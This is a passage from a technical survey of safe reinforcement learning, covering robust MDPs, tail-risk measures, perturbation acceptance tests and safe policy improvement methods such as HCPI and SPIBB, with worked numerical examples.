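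Another difficulty is that a policy may need memory to achieve the best guarantee when the set contains only isolated environments, even if the set is rectangular by state. Suppose that in every second step a program chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but which action leads to which state is unknown. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy without memory tosses a coin each time and guarantees 2.37. A policy that tosses the coin once and then repeats whichever action leads to the reward guarantees 4.29. Memory no longer helps if the set also includes the environments in between, because each action might then lead to the reward half of the time, and the first outcome would reveal nothing useful.

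*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets are in general the only ones for which a Bellman-type equation solves the problem. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls problems with other sets "very unwieldy" for this reason.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

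Even when the owner knows the environment exactly, a single run can go badly. Two measures describe the lower tail of a policy's returns at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%:

- Value at risk is the $\alpha$-quantile, the smallest return $x$ for which $\Pr(G \le x) \ge \alpha$.
- Conditional value at risk is the mean of the worst share $\alpha$ of returns.

Finance texts often state both in terms of losses, which reverses the signs.

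A brisk robot breaks on its first step with probability 0.02, on its second with probability 0.0196 and on its third with probability 0.0192. The corresponding returns are 1.5, 2.85 and 4.07. The first two cases cover only 3.96% of runs, so the 5th percentile is 4.07. The mean of the worst 5% includes just enough of the third case to reach 5%:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1.5 + 0.0196 \times 2.85 + 0.0104 \times 4.07}{0.05} = 2.56.$$

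| Policy | Value | 5th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% | Runs that return less than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Brisk | 12.71 | 4.07 | 2.56 | 18% |
| Fast | 13.79 | 2 | 2 | 26% |
| Reckless | 8.11 | 3 | 3 | 66% |

The brisk and fast policies improve on the baseline's average return but have far worse tails. Brisk has a higher 5th percentile than reckless, but its worst 5% of runs average less because they include first-step breakdowns, which return only half as much under brisk as under reckless.

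Value at risk can jump after a tiny change in the environment. If the probability of breaking under fast falls from 0.05 to 0.049, first-step breakdowns no longer make up all of the worst 5% of runs, and the 5th percentile rises from 2 to 3.8. The mean of the worst 5% rises only from 2 to 2.04.

Conditional value at risk is itself a worst case. It is the lowest mean return that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes without multiplying any of them by more than $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level. For brisk, the worst change raises the probability of a first-step breakdown from 2% to 40% and of a second-step breakdown from 1.96% to 39.2%. The remaining 20.8% goes to a third-step breakdown, and the mean is again 2.56.

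Bad luck and a wrong model can occur together. If brisk's breaking probability is really 0.04, its 5th percentile drops to 2.85 and the mean of its worst 5% to 1.77. A larger fleet reduces only the effect of luck. For 100 brisk robots that break independently with probability 0.02, the 5th percentile of the fleet's average return is about 12.1, well above the baseline. But if the probability is 0.04 for all of them, the fleet's expected average return is about 11.03 whatever its size. So the more robots an owner has, the more they should worry about the uncertainty set rather than the tail of the returns.

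Estimating the tail of the return distribution also takes more test runs than estimating the average. In 30% of samples of 20 brisk runs, no return is as low as the true 5th percentile.

### Tests in perturbed environments

Without a credible uncertainty set, an owner can still run the policy in a deliberately altered simulator. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as an acceptance test for policies that a buyer gets from outside suppliers and can query but not inspect.

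The experiments used three simulated tasks: in one, a four-legged "ant" runs, and in the other two, a car and a simpler "point" robot each have to reach a goal. For each task, two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each ran once with a penalty for unsafe behaviour and once without, producing four policies.

An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds 100. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for every setting and computed an upper bound on the failure probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, which needs no normal approximation. A setting passes if this bound is at most 5%. They adjusted the bounds so that all the bounds in one grid of settings hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

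Without perturbations, only TRPO with the safety penalty passed, and only on the ant and point tasks. The table shows this policy's failure rates in four settings. Gaussian noise levels are fractions of each variable's range.

| Setting | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.8%, pass | 4.6%, fail | 2.9%, pass |
| Gaussian noise on actions, 0.05 | 13.1%, fail | 4.4%, pass | 3.1%, pass |
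| Gaussian noise on observations, 0.05 | 92.0%, fail | 74.1%, fail | 38.9%, fail |
| Bounded "adversarial" noise on observations, 0.06 | 3.1%, pass | 4.7%, fail | 2.9%, pass |

Observation noise reduces reward the most. On the ant task, it cuts the average reward from 2,863 to −52, so a policy that looks nearly faultless in the noise-free simulator becomes useless with noisy sensors.

Uniform noise of 0.05 on the car's observations causes 56% of runs to fail, while the adversarial attack at 0.06 causes only 4.7% to fail. An attack that finds the worst disturbance within a limit should do at least as much harm as random noise within the same limit, so either the noise and the attack use different scales, or the attack is far from the worst case. In both cases, passing the adversarial test doesn't establish the policy's minimum performance over all disturbances of that size.

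The car also passes with some action noise, with a failure rate of 4.4%, but fails without it, with a rate of 4.6%. Both rates have standard errors of about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. A map of passes and failures makes the results look much more certain than they are when a policy is this close to the threshold.

A policy can also pass the test while its value falls. When GS and colleagues delayed the car's actions, its policy passed in 7 of 12 settings, all of them with a delay, although they call the policy unreliable under delay. Its average reward fell from about 23 with no delay to 19 with a delay of five steps. The test limits how often a policy fails, but determining whether it beats the baseline also requires comparing their rewards under the same perturbations.

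Their lower bounds on reward help little with that comparison on the car and point tasks. On the point task, the average reward is 21.7 and the lower bound is −278, even after 10,000 episodes. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and the gap of about 300 implies that the returns were assumed to span a range of about 20,000. Narrowing the gap to 2 without reducing that range would take 225 million episodes. The bound applies to the average over runs, so single runs can fall below it, although GS and colleagues describe it as a minimum reward.

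Testing a finite set of settings certifies performance only in those settings, unless the owner knows how performance varies between them. The robot's value always falls as its breaking probability rises, so a test at 0.04 gives the worst case for the whole range from 0 to 0.04. The car's failure rate doesn't follow the labelled difficulty of its surroundings in this way. It rises from 4.6% to 18.9% in the "mild" layout, but only to 15.8% in the "hard" one. Testing only the settings that seem most extreme could therefore miss the worst one.

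Certifying a single setting can take few runs if the policy rarely fails. With GS and colleagues' method, certifying a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 306 if 10 fail, and 2,275 if 100 fail. Certifying a grid of nine settings, with 90% confidence in the whole grid, takes at least 88 runs per setting.

### The objection that worst cases are too pessimistic

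Choosing brisk instead of fast raises the guaranteed value from 9.62 to 11.03, but lowers the value by 1.08 if the earlier breaking probabilities are right. Fast's worst case occurs at a breaking probability of 0.12, more than twice the earlier figure. An owner who considers every probability in each range equally likely would average the values over the range. The averages are 13.56 for fast and 12.81 for brisk, so this owner would choose fast.

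Wide ranges also favour the policy with the most data, which is usually the baseline. If brisk's upper limit rose above 0.056, careful would have the highest worst-case value, and using the robust method would leave the policy unchanged. The objection is strongest when the ranges are guesses, because whoever guesses them determines the answer.

Collecting more data can shrink the uncertainty set. If the estimate for fast stayed at 0.05, about 1,500 logged fast steps would lower its upper limit to 0.09. The worst-case value of fast would then be 11.05, just above brisk's. But collecting those steps requires driving fast, which the owner may want to avoid.

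Another reply is to rule out combinations that can't occur. Suppose the robot has one loose part that shakes at either the brisk or the fast speed, and nobody knows which. Either brisk breaks with probability 0.04 and fast never breaks, or fast breaks with probability 0.12 and brisk never does. A policy that drives fast with probability 0.25 at each step and briskly otherwise has a breaking probability of 0.03 in both cases, and its value is 12.80. An sa-rectangular set would allow both faults at once, which would lower this policy's worst-case value to 10.55, so the owner would reject it in favour of brisk. The set that allows only one fault at a time is still s-rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation still gives the correct value for this policy.

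Linking the transition probabilities across states and actions doesn't always raise the worst-case value. Grand-Clément considers sets in which every transition is a known mixture of a few unknown factors that vary independently. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the worst-case value is the same as for the corresponding sa-rectangular set. The worst version of each factor is the one that leads to the least valuable states, and it is the same wherever that factor appears, so choosing it separately for each state and action wouldn't lower the value further.

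A third kind of set, used in the "lightning does not strike twice" model, allows the transition probabilities to depart from their estimates at most $k$ times in a run. If the robot can have only one step with the breaking probability at its upper limit, fast is worth at least 12.92 and brisk 12.48, so fast is the robust choice. With two such steps, the figures are 12.24 and 12.29, so brisk is slightly better. Grand-Clément points out that this model lets the policy depend on how many departures have occurred. A real robot usually can't observe that number, since one breakdown isn't enough to tell whether its probability was 0.05 or 0.12. The extra information makes no difference for policies that keep to one speed.

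The remaining reply keeps the set of environments but changes the quantity. Petrik and colleagues use the worst-case improvement over the baseline, comparing both policies in the same environment. This leads to the same choice for the robot, because the careful policy is worth 10 in every environment in the set.

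## Testing that a learned policy is no worse than the baseline

Worst-case values and intervals still leave the owner to decide whether to run the learned policy or keep the baseline. Safe policy improvement methods make that decision by a rule with a known error rate. Such a method takes logged data, returns a policy $\pi$, and guarantees that

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

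As in the earlier definition of a safe policy, the probability refers to the data, and $\delta$ is the permitted error rate.

The margin $\zeta$ is the loss the owner is willing to tolerate. If the baseline is the careful robot, with a value of 10, a margin of 2 would accept the reckless policy, with a value of 8.11. A small margin is still useful, because a policy exactly as good as the baseline almost never passes a test with $\zeta = 0$, however much data there is. With $\zeta = 0.5$ and returns as variable as the brisk robot's, about 300 test runs give such a policy an 80% chance of passing. But if each new policy becomes the next baseline, ten updates with $\zeta = 0.5$ could lose 5, half of the careful robot's value, without any update violating its guarantee. Comparing every candidate with the original baseline prevents these losses from accumulating.

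The error rate $\delta$ limits how often a project adopts a policy worse than its baseline, not the share of adopted policies that are worse. Suppose 1,000 projects each train one candidate, and 900 of the candidates are worse than their baselines. A test with $\delta = 0.05$ passes at most 45 of these on average. If it passes 45 of them and half of the 100 good candidates, 45 of the 95 adopted policies are worse than the baselines they replaced. A method that always returns the baseline also satisfies the guarantee, so a comparison of methods must also consider how often each finds an improvement.

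### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced a method that uses logged runs and the probability with which each logged action was chosen. The user supplies $\delta$ and a minimum value, usually an estimate of the baseline's value.

1. Put one fifth of the runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for one candidate policy. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the test, take the one with the highest estimated value. If none seems likely to pass, take the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
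3. Use importance sampling on the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum value. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The data are split because a search tends to select policies that look good by luck. The search uses one part, and only the one candidate it selects is tested on the other. Testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either if it passes can raise the chance of a wrong acceptance to as much as $2\delta$. With thousands of candidates, the test would be almost meaningless.

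Step 3 can use a concentration inequality, Student's t-test or a bias-corrected bootstrap. Thomas and colleagues call the method "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality, which holds for any distribution of returns between known limits. They call it "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions.

They compared the concentration inequality, the t-test and the bootstrap on samples from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the concentration inequality never gave a bound above the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below the permitted 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. The normal approximation was too lenient for five test runs of the brisk robot because the rare outcomes there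 were bad. A t-test can therefore be too strict on a reweighted log and too lenient on direct test runs of a policy that seldom fails.

In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method with the concentration inequality found improvements from 900 logged runs. With only 50 runs it never changed the policy, partly because the search overfitted and chose candidates that did very well on the training set but failed the test. To reduce overfitting, Thomas and colleagues restricted the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and chose the mixing weight by cross-validation. At a weight of 0.5, for example, an action with probability 0.4 can move only to between 0.2 and 0.7. The method then needed only 400 runs. It wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car trials and in none of the trials on a small grid and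 a digital marketing task, although it was set to allow 5%. The bounds were thus much stricter than necessary, so the method needed more data than it should have.

A test against a fixed minimum value can work as designed and still pass a policy that is worse than the baseline, because the minimum may be set too low. If the owner estimates the careful robot's value at 9.5 when it is actually 10, a policy worth 9.6 will pass once the test set is large enough. *CSPI-MT* (2024) raises this uncertainty about the baseline as a limitation. The owner can avoid the problem by estimating the improvement over the baseline directly from the log and requiring its lower bound to exceed zero.

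### Comparing both policies in the same environment

A similar problem arises when the owner has a set of possible environments instead of a sample of returns. One cautious test compares the learned policy's lowest value over the set with the baseline's highest. But these two values may come from different environments, and only one environment is real. Petrik and colleagues instead look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement,

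$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\big[J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_b)\big],$$

where both values use the same transition function $P$. They call this minimising the robust baseline regret. The baseline itself scores zero, so the best policy never scores below zero, and it is at least as good as the baseline whenever the set contains the true environment.

Their example has two actions and two possible environments.

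| Policy | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First action | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither action alone guarantees a gain, because each has the same value as the baseline in one environment. The even mixture gains 0.5 over the baseline in both. It fails the separate test, however, because its lowest value, 1.5, is below the baseline's highest value, 2. The baseline also fails this test when compared with itself. An owner who maximised the worst-case value would choose the second action, which is not guaranteed to improve on the baseline. The example also shows that the best answer may have to randomise, although the best policy in a known MDP never has to.

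The separate test can reject a policy that is clearly better than the baseline. In another example from the paper, the learned policy takes a better action in a state whose outcome is known and copies the baseline in a state whose outcome is uncertain. Depending on the uncertain outcome, the baseline is worth −10 or +10 and the learned policy −9 or +11. The separate test compares the learned policy's lower value, −9, with the baseline's higher value, +10, and rejects the learned policy even though it is better by 1 in either case.

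The same loss occurs with statistical estimates. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, requiring one policy's 95% lower bound to exceed the other's 95% upper bound takes about twice as many runs as requiring a 95% lower bound on the difference to exceed zero. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) uses separate bounds in environments that change over time. Its method forecasts both policies' future values and updates only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current safe policy's upper bound.

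Finding a fixed policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline is NP-hard, even if transition probabilities can vary independently for every state and action, a condition that makes ordinary worst-case values tractable. The joint comparison is harder because the worst environment has to be bad for the learned policy and good for the baseline at once, so it can't be found one state at a time from a single policy's values. Petrik and colleagues prove the hardness by encoding logical puzzles as pairs of MDPs.

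Their practical method assumes that the log gives the exact transition probabilities of the baseline's actions. The baseline's value is then the same in every environment that remains possible, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because the baseline usually produced the data, so its actions are the best documented, and because errors in shared transitions tend to affect both policies alike. In a grid problem modelled on customers using a website, the method improved on the baseline even with few samples, while the policy that treated the estimated model as exact could be much worse than the baseline. The method also did best in most cases in a battery-trading task, where the battery's physics were known and only the price movements were uncertain.

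In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) object that the assumption fails for a baseline that takes every action some of the time. The method then treats all transitions as exact and reduces to ordinary training on the estimated model. They also report that the safety test needed to keep a guarantee failed every time in their experiments. Petrik and colleagues defined their problem for a deterministic baseline, which avoids the first objection but produces no data about alternative actions.

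### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation by restricting which policies the training may consider. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ examples as uncertain.
3. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the log, and start with the baseline as the current policy.
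4. Compute the current policy's action values in the estimated model.
5. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-documented action with the highest value.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only C's value is uncertain. If the estimated values are 5, 7 and 9, the new policy keeps C at its baseline probability of 0.2, because its high estimate may be luck, and chooses B with probability 0.8. If C's estimate is 1 instead, the policy still chooses C with probability 0.2. A variant, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, treats the baseline's probability as an upper limit and would drop C. Dropping an action with a low estimate usually helps, but the variant loses the formal guarantee because the low estimate may also be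 wrong.

For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds with

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big[J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_{\hat M}(\pi_b)\big],$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return and $\hat M$ is the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the bracket is the improvement that the model predicts. If the prediction exceeds the allowance, $\zeta$ is negative and the method guarantees a real gain.

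In practice the allowance is too large for the formula to give useful assurance at the thresholds people use, so the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from experiments. The main experiments used a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With $N_\wedge = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is 128, although no policy's value can exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each state-action pair outside the uncertain set.

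In those experiments, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, trained a policy on each dataset, and reported the mean value of all the trained policies and of the worst 1%. The second figure reflects variation between datasets rather than bad luck within a run. On the grid, the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the optimal policy had a value of 0.6.

- Ordinary training on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% were far below it, at times even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a big log might contain one or two examples, and a lucky example could send the new policy the wrong way.
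- A robust MDP method learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.
- A method that penalises rarely seen actions had one of the best averages at a penalty of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary training, at 0.004 it began to ignore the goal, and even at the best setting some small datasets led to very poor policies.
- $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB matched the best average, and its worst 1% stayed above the baseline. The original SPIBB was slightly behind and fell a little below the baseline with ten logged runs and a low threshold. At $N_\wedge = 20$ both were safe and still came close to the optimum with large datasets.

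High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe on the same task, but with $\delta = 0.9$, which Laroche and colleagues chose because it performed best. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), the earlier version of the paper, points out that this setting gives a confidence of only 10%. The near-safety is therefore also an experimental finding, not the result of a strong guarantee. Importance sampling needs no model and works with infinitely many states, but the data it requires can grow exponentially with the length of a run. For a fixed $V_{\max}$, SPIBB's allowance grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

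The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the baseline is. On random MDPs with 50 states, where the baseline was only a tenth of the way from random to optimal, ordinary training was safe and had the best average, while SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets. When the baseline was nine tenths of the way, all methods except SPIBB had unsafe worst cases. "Safe" is approximate here. Laroche and colleagues consider even a share of −50% a good result for such a strong baseline, which means ending up 85% of the way from random to optimal instead of 90%.

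They also combined SPIBB with a neural network for the simulated helicopter task. Instead of using exact counts, they added up the logged situations with the same action, weighting each by how close it was to the current situation. Over 300 runs per setting, the same network trained without SPIBB did worse than the baseline on average, and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB beat the baseline on average with a threshold of 1, but needed a threshold of 8 to beat it in the worst 10% of runs. An owner who tuned the threshold by average performance could easily set it too low.

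### Reducing the data requirement

The factor $2^{|S|}$ is in SPIBB's formula because an action might lead to any state. The formula takes the logarithm of this factor, so the required number of examples grows in proportion to the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this growth by rewriting each random outcome as a series of yes-or-no questions. Did the action lead to state 1? If not, did it lead to state 2? Each question has one unknown probability, which we can estimate from the log. The questions add steps to the process, but these steps carry no reward and no discount, so every policy keeps its value. The rewriting happens only in the proof, and the SPIBB algorithm runs as before.

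The new formula replaces the argument of the logarithm with $8|S|^2|A|^2/\delta$. The table shows how many examples are needed per state-action pair with four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $V_{\max} = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and an allowance of 0.1.

| States | Original formula | Formula of Wienhöft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

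Wienhöft and colleagues describe the saving at around a hundred states as a factor of 10, but their formulas give a factor of about 5. For a very small problem such as the two-state robot, the original formula requires fewer examples. Wienhöft and colleagues also use the exact distribution of each yes-or-no probability to reduce the required number of examples further, but at 100 states it is still above 10 million, which they call infeasible in practice.

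They therefore tested the improvement indirectly. They set a practical threshold for the original method, computed the $\zeta$ it implied, and found the smaller thresholds that give the same $\zeta$ under the new formulas. With these smaller thresholds, the policy on the 5 × 5 grid began to beat the baseline with about half as much data. This shows that the original thresholds were higher than their guarantee required, but this $\zeta$ is still far too large to reassure an owner. Wienhöft and colleagues also warn that the guarantee for Soft-SPIBB relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

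Knowledge of the environment can further reduce the amount of data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) covers tasks in which different transitions are known to share the same unknown probability. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every cell. If 50 cells each have ten logged examples of the same kind of move, standard SPIBB with a threshold of 100 copies the baseline in all of them. The parametric version pools the examples into a count of 500, so it can improve the policy in every cell.

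Engelen and colleagues also remove actions that can't be part of an optimal policy under any transition probabilities. They do this before looking at any data, by computing the values that would result if every chance event went as well as possible and if every one went as badly as possible. For the breakdown robot this would remove no actions, because any speed might turn out never to break it. Engelen and colleagues report that their techniques together reduce the data needed by "multiple orders of magnitude". The reduction depends on the owner being right about the structure. If half of the cells are more slippery than the others, the pooled estimate is wrong for all of them, and more data won't correct it.

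### Abstaining and testing several candidates

SPIBB returns to the baseline when an action has too few examples. A learner can also defer to the baseline when several good policies disagree. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies this for one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. The algorithm uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value. It then collects every policy that isn't clearly worse according to the data, and makes each one abstain wherever it disagrees with the top policy. It uses the other half to choose one of these abstaining policies, with a small bonus for abstaining that controls how often the policy abstains. When the chosen policy abstains, the algorithm uses the baseline's decision.

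Sawarni and colleagues choose the bonus by trying five values from 0 to 0.2. They test the resulting policies on separate data, starting with the smallest bonus, and return the first policy whose improvement has a lower bound above zero. Testing $k$ candidates at level $\delta$ could raise the chance of an error to $k\delta$, so they test each at $\delta/k$. For five candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin grows from 1.64 to 2.33 standard errors, so a given improvement needs about twice as much data to pass.

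In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method wrongly accepted a policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than high-confidence policy improvement did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, a simple method that tested only the policy with the highest estimated value did better, so the harm from the extra tests outweighed the benefit of having more policies to choose from. These results cover only two treatments and a single step, whereas in a longer task, abstaining in one state changes which states come next.

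Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates is stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar, because their estimates are correlated. *CSPI-MT*, which chooses cutoffs for rules of the form "treat above this score", uses lower bounds that hold for all the tested cutoffs at once.

Another way to avoid the division is to fix the order of the tests in advance. This suits best-of-$N$ sampling, a common way to improve a language model without retraining it. Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ answers from the baseline and uses the one with the highest proxy reward. In the parcel example, the robot would draw $N$ speed settings from the baseline and use the one with the most parcels dropped off.

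| Number of proposals, $N$ | Average dropped off | Average arriving intact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.42 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 3.72 |
| 8 | 6.33 | 3.48 |
| 12 | 6.78 | 3.09 |
| 16 | 7.06 | 2.73 |

As the number of proposals $N$ grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but the true value peaks at $N = 4$ and is below the baseline's from $N = 13$ onwards. Under a no-harm rule, the owner picks an $N$ that reliably improves on the baseline. The owner first opens the boxes from a sample of baseline rounds to estimate the true value for every $N$. One sample is enough because best-of-$N$ only changes how often each of the baseline's choices gets used. The owner then tests $N = 2, 3, 4, \ldots$ in order, each at the full level $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. A harmful $N$ can pass only if the first harmful one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.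 Among the values that passed, the owner can choose the one with the highest estimated true value. However, an early failure ends the search even if a later $N$ is much better.

### Repeated testing

Thomas and colleagues describe an incremental version of their method for use while data collection continues. It runs the best accepted policy, adds the new runs to the data and tests another candidate. Better policies produce data about the situations that still better policies would lead to. After 200 Mountain Car runs, the incremental version with the t-test or bootstrap averaged 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 when all 200 runs came from the initial policy.

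Each round brings another chance of accepting a bad policy. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To keep the total chance of error to 5% over 20 rounds, an owner can test each round at 0.25%. If the number of rounds has no limit, the owner can test the first at 2.5%, the second at 1.25% and so on, halving the level each time.

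Reusing test data weakens the guarantee further. In the version that Thomas and colleagues recommend, old test runs stay in the test set after an update. Those runs helped determine which policy ran next, so they influenced the data used to produce later candidates. Thomas and colleagues accept this because the effect should be small and the concentration inequality leaves a wide margin. The argument is weaker for the bootstrap because it lacks that margin.

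All these tests also assume that the future resembles the log. A policy that passed a test on data from last year's customers may be worse than the baseline for this year's, and a small $\delta$ doesn't account for this risk.

### Checks during operation and training

A test before deployment accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas a shield checks each action before the program takes it and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Engelen and colleagues mention shielding as a way to constrain a program that explores on its own. Most shields enforce a constraint, but a shield that compares values can also guarantee that the program does no worse than the baseline.

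For the breakdown robot with the uncertain probabilities from the worst-case analysis, driving at a different speed for one step and then returning to careful driving is worth at least 10.14 for brisk, 9.92 for fast and 7.5 for reckless, compared with 10 for staying careful. Suppose a shield permits only careful and brisk steps, and substitutes careful driving whenever the learned policy chooses another speed. Every step then has an advantage of at least zero over the baseline, so by the policy improvement theorem, any learned policy behind this shield is at least as good as the baseline in every environment in the set. However, the shield also blocks fast driving, which is optimal at the original probabilities.

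Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) makes the comparison during training. Before the program learns from a new experience, it forecasts its policy with and without that experience. It scores both policies with its current value estimate and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. This is meant to reject updates that teach the program to exploit a flawed reward.

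This test depends on the evaluator's accuracy. If its estimate of each policy's value can be wrong by $\varepsilon$, its estimate of the difference can be wrong by $2\varepsilon$. Accepting every update with a positive predicted gain can therefore lose up to $2\varepsilon$ each time, and requiring a predicted gain of more than $2\varepsilon$ rules out a loss. Reckless is worth 1.89 less than careful, so an evaluator with errors below 0.94 would never rate reckless higher. But an evaluator that had already learned to reward commanded speed would value reckless at 30 instead of 8.11, and the harmful update would be accepted. The evaluator must therefore be roughly right before the policy can first exploit the reward during training.

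### Outcomes outside the tested reward

All the guarantees above apply to one fixed reward. If the parcel robot's owner uses the number of parcels dropped off as the reward in the test, the policy that always uses setting 4 passes despite its breakages, and more data only makes it more likely to pass.

When several outcomes matter and people can't agree on how to weight them, the owner can test each one separately. *SNPL* (2025) extends high-confidence policy improvement to do this. Its data-splitting version searches for a policy that does well on a goal and has acceptable estimated effects on a set of "guardrail" outcomes. It then tests the guardrails on held-out data and returns to the baseline if the lower bound on any guardrail effect is below zero.

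For the parcel robot, the guardrail could be the number of broken parcels, which averages 0.5 per round under the baseline. Always using setting 3 raises the number of intact parcels from 3 to 5 but doubles the breakages to 1, so it fails. Always using setting 2 delivers 4 intact parcels and breaks none, so it can pass both tests. The owner doesn't have to decide how many intact parcels make up for a broken one, because a policy that is no worse on each outcome is also no worse on any weighted sum of them with nonnegative weights. This holds because value is linear in the reward.

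When a single candidate must pass every guardrail, adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter $\delta$, because a policy that is worse on some outcome can be accepted only if the test for that outcome is wrong. Adding guardrails can also cause more good policies to be rejected. A policy with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Each guardrail also needs a logged outcome. If the faster robot frightens pedestrians and nobody records it, the test can't detect the problem at any $\delta$.

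## How far a learned policy can improve and why it stops short

A test can show that a learned policy is no worse than its baseline, but not how much better it could have been. By definition, no policy can improve on the baseline by more than the baseline's shortfall from the optimum. For the breakdown robot, the largest possible gain is 3.79 over the careful policy and 1.08 over the brisk one. When the optimum is unknown, an upper bound on it still limits the possible gain. The planner that sees the future gives an upper bound of 14.15, so no policy can improve on the careful one by more than 4.15.

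Many training methods also keep the learned policy close to the baseline, because the logged data are most informative about the baseline's behaviour. This further limits how much the learned policy can improve.

### Limits for a policy near the baseline

The chi-squared divergence measures how far the learned policy's occupancy measure departs from the baseline's:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_b}(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_b}(s,a)}-1\right)^2.$$

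It is zero if the two policies divide their time identically, and it grows fast where the learned policy often goes and the baseline rarely does. Let $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the baseline's occupancy measure. Subtracting $\bar R$ from every reward leaves the difference between the two policies unchanged, so

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi_b}\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_b}}-1\right)(R-\bar R)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}}{1-\gamma}.$$

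The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

In the parcel example, $\sigma$ is 1.26 intact parcels per round. A policy that chooses settings 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 and 0 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.4 from the baseline, so it can gain at most 0.8 parcels per round. It gains exactly that much because each setting's probability changes in proportion to how far its reward lies from the average. Always driving at setting 3 gains 2 parcels per round, below its limit of 3.01. If the learned policy takes an action that the baseline never takes, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

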